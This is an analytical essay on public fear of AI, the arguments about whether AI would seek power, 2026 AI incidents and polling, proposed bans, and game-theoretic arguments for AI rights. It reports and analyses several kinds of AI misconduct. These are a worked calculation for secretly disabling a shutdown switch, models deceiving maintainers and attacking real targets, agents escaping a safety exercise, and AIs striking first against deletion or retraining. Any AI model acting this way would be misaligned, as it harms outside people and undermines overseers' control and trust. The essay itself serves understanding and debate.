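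The US Army gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million men during the First World War, and in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank races. His book contributed to immigration laws that kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as the Nazis were gaining strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

If a machine became more intelligent than any human, people who owe their position to the belief that the most intelligent should rule would have to give up their position to the machine or give up the belief. Cave suggests that people outside this elite may be less alarmed, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

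He offers this as an explanation of the fear and does not argue that the fear is false. To reject a belief only because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Its origin can still affect how much weight it deserves, as an example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and then learns that many people are afraid of it. If people would be afraid 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 30 percent of the time when it was not, the chance of danger rises to

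0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 percent.

If people's culture would have made them equally afraid whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear is not evidence either way. The estimated probability of danger then returns to its initial 10 percent, and any other evidence of danger still counts. Even without the fear as evidence, the probability can be high enough to justify a precaution that takes little money or effort.

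The same applies to people who are calm about AI. The British magazine New Humanist notes that the investor Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI regulation, has put money into several AI companies. His financial interest is a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't affect whether his arguments are sound.

Survey results also count somewhat against Cave's explanation. If threatened status were the main source of the fear, people who work with their minds should be the most afraid. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, occupation made no difference to people's preferences about AI regulation, and in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, AI researchers saw less danger than the public did. Neither survey measured whether people thought intelligence gave anyone a right to rule, so the results test his explanation only loosely.

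Colonial history can also frighten people without misleading them. Cave mentions H. G. Wells, whose novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898) compares a Martian invasion to European settlers' destruction of the Tasmanians. The histories of the Tasmanians and the Māori show that better-armed newcomers sometimes take everything. A reader can learn this without believing that the newcomers had any right to do so.

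### Whether intelligence brings a wish to rule

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive for power because the two went together among our ancestors. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and among violent primates intelligence helped individuals dominate others. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

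Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but only the males fight for dominance, when they compete for mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These examples show that intelligence does not always produce such an urge in animals, but an AI system might seek power for other reasons.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, an idea that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised. As New Humanist summarises it, a superintelligence would seek more resources and remove obstacles whatever its goal, and people could be both a resource and an obstacle.

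Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of finishing a task if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 30 percent chance its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. It could secretly disable the switch, but would certainly fail if caught. If it disables the switch and *d* is the probability of getting caught, its chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which is above 63 percent whenever *d* is below 30 percent.

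The task could be curing a disease or sorting invoices. The calculation doesn't require an instinct to survive or a wish to rule, so Zador and LeCun could be right about instincts and still be wrong about the danger. But it does assume that the system gives weight only to finishing the task. Developers try to train systems to respect their operators' wishes, and good monitoring raises *d*. The argument therefore identifies an incentive that many goals create, but leaves open how often training and oversight will overcome it.

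### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not compare AI with a group of people at all. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to have large effects, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies.

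They argue that we should worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People have power mostly because of their tools. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful. AI is another tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. They think the system will rarely be far ahead of those people, except at tasks such as chess where speed is decisive.

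Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps in the fear of superintelligence: systems gain power as they become more capable, and powerful systems then escape human control. Researchers who share the fear tend to concentrate on the second step, trying to ensure *alignment*, which means that a system reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by giving systems only the access they need, monitoring them and installing automatic cut-offs.

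They think there will be time to do this because organisations change slowly. Electric generators produced little measurable gain in productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. AI agents have since become much more capable, so that figure is weak evidence about 2026, though the argument about organisations may still hold.

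In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much responsibility. A robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. A system might behave well only until it has power, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

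They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. But if a decision cannot wait, a 2 percent chance that comes from ignorance counts as much as one that comes from randomness. Study can reduce ignorance, unlike randomness, but it takes time and reliable instruments. The astronomers had years to spare and good instruments, and it is far from clear that AI researchers have either.

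Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the harm that acting on a mistaken fear could do. Keeping advanced AI in a few hands could help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and deny useful tools to people defending computer networks. Spreading AI widely has the opposite advantages and dangers. Their essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to give AI control may be strongest.

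### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Hanson, Zador and LeCun all wrote before anyone could watch AI agents work alone for long periods. An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence of how such agents behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs a model took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

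AISI counted 19 such actions, of which 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

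Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which a general drive for power might have led them to do. In that respect, the incident fits Zador and LeCun's view fairly well.

It also gives some support to both sides of the argument about normal technology. Ordinary defences worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But AI safety experts had given the models open internet access before anyone had established that they would use it safely. AISI had also switched off some of the models' safeguards, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted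 means, though misconduct also occurred in some runs without that fault.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. This doesn't clearly count against Hanson's expectation that AIs will be divided, because these agents all had the same task, unlike AIs working for rival companies.

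AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own work, all indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of them added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 added. Adding an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 attempts.

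Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the six, the mismatch was clear only with some wordings of the question. Asking a model what it ought to do seems a poor test of what it will do during a long and difficult task. The mismatch is a problem for Hanson, who relies on companies to discover bad values by testing, and for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that unsuitable systems will fail early trials.

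The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. If so, some of the improvement could disappear outside tests.

The models' reasoning was also one-sided. Every clearly invalid argument about the target favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated and that attacking was therefore acceptable. Anthropic found a similar bias when it reviewed other incidents, along with "recklessness" in pursuing narrow tasks. People also believe what suits them, so the models may be humanlike, as Hanson predicted, but this likeness is not very reassuring.

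These results show that this kind of misconduct can occur without a malicious user, and that it was not limited to one model. They do not indicate how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the incident involved a few runs of a hacking exercise under unusual conditions and the follow-up was designed to reproduce it.

In October, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised this rating from "very low". METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less credit to their training or Anthropic's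 safeguards, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, although it removed nothing. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the main protection will weaken as models improve, unless training and safeguards improve too. In that case, the models' greater ability is itself a reason for concern, which the ability of a community of grain traders or chemists never was.

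None of this shows that later systems will be misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow, and such a change could be for better or worse. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Good scores are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

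### Where the comparison with minorities holds and where it breaks

| Point of comparison | Human minorities | AI systems | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How frightened people judge them | As one group with one purpose | Often as a single actor called "AI" | Yes |
| Psychology | The same as the majority's | Partly learned from human writing, with no evolved instincts | Only in part |
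| Growth in numbers | Takes generations | Developers can run many copies at once | No |
| Speed of change | Slow | New models appear within months | No |
| Moral standing | Certain | Unsettled | Not yet known |
| What suspicion responds to | Mostly ancestry or religion | Sometimes conduct, sometimes the mere idea of a machine mind | Depends on the person |

The charge of othering is strongest when people treat all AI systems as alike. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5 come from the same company but behaved very differently in the same experiment. Condemning the first for what the second did resembles blaming every Jew in the Pale for the tsar's murder. Such generalizing is less unreasonable with AI, because models from one developer are likely to share training methods and data, so a fault in one is some evidence about the others.

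People can predict how strangers will behave because they share a psychology. Someone who has never met a Ugandan Asian shopkeeper can still assume that he loves his children and fears prison. Zador and LeCun make a good case that AI systems lack the evolved urge to dominate, but by the same reasoning these systems also lack evolved sympathy. Training may supply a substitute, but the gap between models' statements and their actions is a reason to check whether it does.

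Copying a model also copies its faults, which can make simultaneous failures more likely. If each of ten human guards has an independent 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that all ten will accept is one in 100 billion billion. Ten copies of one model that receive the same misleading message could all fail together about 1 percent of the time. Real copies are less uniform than that. Mythos 5, for example, misbehaved in only nine of its 43 runs. Copying also helps with safety, because researchers can put a model through the same situation hundreds of times, which they can't do with a person.

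People may have generations of experience living beside a minority, but an AI system's good record can become outdated when a new model replaces the one that earned it. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that systems will earn trust step by step, unless companies make each new model earn it again.

The harm done by a mistaken policy depends partly on whether its target has moral standing. Restricting a petrol additive cannot wrong the additive, but restricting an AI system might wrong the system. If some AI systems can suffer, mistreating them could be a very large wrong, because there may be so many copies.

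The last row of the table can be used to tell prejudice from caution in a particular person. Someone whose suspicion is based on conduct should become less afraid as evidence of good conduct accumulates. Some people who fear AI would not, because they think a dangerous system would behave well in order to hide. Some of them may have a fear that no evidence could remove, but some discounting of good behaviour is reasonable if models behave better when they appear to recognise a test, because passing one is then weaker evidence than it seems.

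American analysts had a similar problem with the missile gap until satellites showed them territory they had been unable to search. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers can examine the inner workings of their own models, an advantage no government has had over a minority or a foreign rival. How much this helps depends on whether researchers can learn to interpret what they find.

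## What fear has and has not produced in AI policy

Fear of AI does not reliably lead to restriction. In September 2026, nearly two thirds of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and almost three quarters were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival, but Congress had passed no law limiting how capable an AI system may become.

### What Americans feared in autumn 2026

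Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned about a threat to human survival and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

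Much of this alarm had little to do with machines being superior. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Such trucks could replace him if they were cheaper, even if they drove no better than he does.

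Most worried people did not want development to stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent preferred slowing down. Even if everyone who wanted a stop was concerned about human survival, they would make up only 41 percent of those concerned. Independent safety standards had 86 percent support, even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

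The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, based on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reports that 82 percent thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable. People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, so the true figure may be lower. The statement also falls short of a permanent ban, since a company could meet its condition.

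Public alarm had risen well before politicians acted on it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. In February 2026, 63 percent already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That is close to the AP-NORC figure in September, although Pew also let people answer "not sure".

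Between those two surveys, AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed, but members of Congress and governors began publishing plans to regulate it. The incidents and the approaching midterm elections explain the timing of those plans better than a general rise in fear does. Senator Bernie Sanders also tied the timing to the elections, saying in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

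YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, at 45 and 44 percent. This fits the fact that progressives proposed the strictest bill.

### What governments and companies did

| Measure | What prompted it | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
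|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | A data leak and missing age checks | One company's service | Ended after four weeks |
| State laws against AI personhood, from 2022 | Mainly campaigns for the rights of nature | Legal status | In force in several states |
| US bill to halt new data centres, March 2026 | The dangers of AI in general | Construction | Not passed |
| US bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Agents escaping their developers' control | Systems that outperform people | Not passed |
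| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Failures to contain its own models | Some of its training | Ended |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Harm from uses such as hiring and lending | Specified uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese use of American chips abroad | Chips in certain data centres | In force |

None of the measures in force depends on whether a machine outperforms people. This is limited evidence against the claim that superior ability itself provokes restriction, because no system clearly counted as superintelligent when governments adopted these measures. The bill to ban superintelligence, by contrast, would restrict AI on the basis of superior ability.

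### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Eleven days earlier a software fault had shown some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check whether users were children.

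Those complaints would have applied to a much less capable product. In January 2021, after the death of a ten-year-old girl, the Garante had ordered TikTok to block users whose age the company could not verify. Because the Garante treated a video app in much the same way, ChatGPT's perceived superiority explains little of the action against it.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers' output. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who posted their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. The use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, which may partly explain the recovery.

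Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 programmers and found more mixed effects. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because they were no longer spending time fixing ChatGPT's mistakes. The block doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Italian programming, though code on GitHub is weak evidence of how it affected translators or students.

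Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate. BEUC, a European consumers' organisation, worried instead that people would have too little protection in the years before the EU's AI law took effect. The workarounds partly support Salvini, because a block cannot protect those who evade it. But the block also gave the Garante bargaining power. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training. The age check relied on users telling the truth. Even so, these were real gains for four weeks' inconvenience, so the block is hard to call an overreaction.

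### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, 2023 and 2024, respectively. A legal person need not be human. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

AI is only one of the things these laws cover. Idaho's also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's covers plants, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Legislators were reacting mostly to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and lakes, rather than to fear that machines might soon rival people.

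Later proposals have focused on AI. An Ohio bill of 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Her concern is practical, since a company might otherwise blame its software for a crime. A later legislature could repeal any of these laws, though some advocates of AI rights would object to settling AI's legal status so early.

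### A ban on machines that outperform people

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest attempt to prohibit superior ability itself. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

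The part about destroying humanity describes a danger, but a system could outperform people at most tasks without harming anyone. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a regulator might have argued that some models already on sale did so. The later wording is narrower, but which systems it covers would still depend largely on whether the regulator compared them with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

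The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter, a kind of licence, to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

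Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. AI companies would also have to give the department complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

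A limit on computing operations is easy to check but soon goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for an equally capable system by two-thirds each year, a system that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the limit. Wilkins reports that the head of the department could adjust the limit as the technology advances. This solves the problem but gives one official a great deal of discretion.

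### Whether the ban is panic

The sponsors were reacting to recent events. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems. In one case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

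But Sanders had wanted to restrain the industry before these incidents. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards against AI's dangers. In June he proposed a tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. In his statements he attacks "Big Tech oligarchs" as often as he warns about machines. Many voters share his distrust, with 74 percent telling Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even the moratorium bill is therefore partly about who owns the technology.

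Business groups regard such measures as fear in place of policy. Daniel Castro, president of a technology think tank, calls the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The Texas Association of Business (2026) had already objected to the data centre bill, arguing that Sanders assumed the worst and ignored evidence. The association preferred targeted rules for demonstrable risks.

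Some people who build AI disagree with them. The Associated Press, in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), quotes two who support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and objects to the gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Both know the technology well and may have something to lose by speaking out, but they chose to speak, so their views may not represent those of their colleagues.

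Some opposition to the bill comes from people who do not think AI is safe. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors and shares their wish for stronger safeguards, but it did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive called for "a more measured approach".

Banning AI systems based on their ability is easier to defend if nobody can establish how a very capable system will behave. In 2026, some models' judgments of right and wrong were poor predictors of what they did. Ability is easier to measure than future behavior, much as British leaders in 1938 could judge the Sudetenland's military value better than Hitler's aims. But such a ban also stops systems that would have been safe and useful, and the loss grows with every year the ban lasts.

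Lifting the ban would be easier than recovering from a superintelligence that people could not control, which favours acting early. That argument is weaker if politicians never lift the ban. Congress made Chinese exclusion indefinite although it was meant to be temporary, and this ban would have no expiry date. The temporary pause also has a weakness, because the government would decide when to meet the condition for ending it. A president who wanted AI stopped could prolong the pause by leaving the new department short of staff, while one who opposed the law could end it sooner by filling the department quickly and issuing weak rules.

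The bill would also restrict only companies that the United States can regulate. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence elsewhere. How much danger it averted would depend heavily on whether China joined an agreement, and China's signature would not be enough without a way to verify its compliance.

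### What the new Congress may do

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats then won control of both houses in November, and some of them want to move quickly. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda "on day one". Ted Lieu, one of the party's leaders in the House, accused Republicans of letting the industry go unchecked, but that criticism falls well short of endorsing a ban. Wilkins thinks it is uncertain whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

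The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Donald Trump could veto it, and an override would need two thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders has since declared a national emergency over AI, but a senator's declaration has no legal force.

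Rules for testing and reporting have better prospects. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that safety requirements seemed to have bipartisan support, possibly including independent tests and incident reports. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act relies on the concepts of catastrophic risk and independent verification organisations. On the day Sanders announced his ban, two House members from different parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish standards for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that those standards would be voluntary.

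Many voters would find voluntary standards too weak. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But in the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A party that expects no credit for regulating AI has less reason to oppose the industry, which may help explain why there is so little federal law on AI despite widespread public concern.

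States have moved faster, but also mostly toward oversight. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced his own plan.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work, though no American law required it to. On 18 August 2026 Axios reported a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

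In both cases OpenAI stopped because of problems with control and did not cite its models' ability. The September pause lasted 11 days, about 3 percent of a year, so it would have been worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the chance of a serious escape. Laboratories worldwide observed the biologists' pause on recombinant DNA, but this one covered only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep working.

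Critics can fairly say that such pauses depend on the company's goodwill. Sanders's office noted in early September that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay their work if it outran their safeguards, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep that promise. This charge was too sweeping, since OpenAI had already paused some training by then and stopped work again later that month. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed. Casar objected that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

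### Europe's postponement

The EU had the strictest general law on AI, the AI Act, but delayed a large part of it. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were supposed to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

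In 2025 dozens of European companies called for a two-year delay. More than a hundred campaign groups opposed it and described the wider package of changes as a historic rollback of digital rights. Their complaint is understandable, because people turned down by a faulty hiring system gain nothing from the extra time. Rules that companies cannot follow would not help those people much either, but one postponement can lead to more.

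The same amendment that delayed the broad high-risk rules, which cover hiring and lending, added a narrow ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. Legislators passed the ban quickly because such apps plainly hurt people, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, told a congressional committee that "fear-based" rules from Europe and American states threatened the success of the United States. But fear was evidently not strong enough to keep the high-risk rules on schedule.

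Europe also shows that a government can regulate capable systems without banning them. Under other provisions of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The Sanders–Casar bill uses essentially the same threshold. A European developer whose model exceeds the threshold must test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but may keep selling it, whereas the American bill would stop development until a new department had written its rules.

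### When the feared party is China

Fear can also discourage restriction. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said at the United Nations, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". The Texas Association of Business made the same argument when it said a moratorium "hands the future to China".

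About eight in ten voters told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So far, the president's fear of competition from China has affected policy more than the public's fear of losing control of AI.

His government does restrict AI when the restrictions affect China. Chinese developers had been using American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

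This is fear of a rival that might catch up. Trump says China is behind, so the rule is preventive action, and like the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, it could provoke the weaker side. It can also defeat its own purpose. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called earlier controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but the effect he describes is plausible and would be hard to undo.

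It is less clear whether fear of China makes AI advance faster overall. American companies would be racing one another for customers anyway, and the chip rule slows Chinese developers. But the fear removes a reason for American companies to slow down, since any pause at home seems to help China. Export controls could instead give the leading country enough time to pause, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes them for that kind of reason. The Commerce Department can amend its chip rule if circumstances change. On 3 December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, and repealing those would take another act of Congress.

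## Proposals to accommodate AI systems, and the case against

Bans, pauses and chip rules restrict the people who build or buy AI. A small group of lawyers and philosophers would also give the systems themselves some of the legal rights that companies have. Most leave aside whether AI can feel anything. They argue that an advanced system with no lawful way to pursue its goals has good reason to fight, and that people would be safer if it had something to lose.

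Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, give the most detailed version in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have what they call moderate power. Rights would change little for weaker systems, which people can switch off whenever they like, or for much stronger ones, which have nothing to fear from people.

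### Why each side would strike first

Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner may retrain or delete it. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system sharing 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one sharing 80 percent, so the owner wants to replace the first with the second. A system that can plan has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off. Courts and police would side with the owner, which gives the system a reason to disable them too.

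Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AIs in which either side can attack. People attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them, while an attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People strike | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs strike** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

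If people strike, the AIs get 1,000 by striking back and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by striking and 3,000 by holding back. Striking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore strike and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect assumptions that a winner gains what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is easier than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and say they chose the hardest one to escape. They also treat all AIs as one player. Robin Hanson would object, because he expects rival AIs to restrain one another.

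Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing worse to fear.

### Why a right not to be switched off is not enough

One obvious remedy is to forbid owners to delete an AI or rewrite its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them around the clock. Salib and Goldstein model the result like this:

| | People exploit AIs | People leave AIs alone |
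|---|---|---|
| **AIs strike** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs obey** | AIs 1,500, people 3,500 | 3,000 each |

AIs that expect exploitation now do better by obeying, and people do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. The result is a kind of peace, but if people became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs could gain 5,000 by striking.

The peace also depends on the exact numbers. The protection transfers 1,500 from people to AIs. The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AIs will strike, and it must leave people with more than 3,000, or they will break the arrangement. Both conditions can hold only if an unopposed strike is worth more than 4,000. At 3,999, no transfer works, even though the original dilemma is just as bad.

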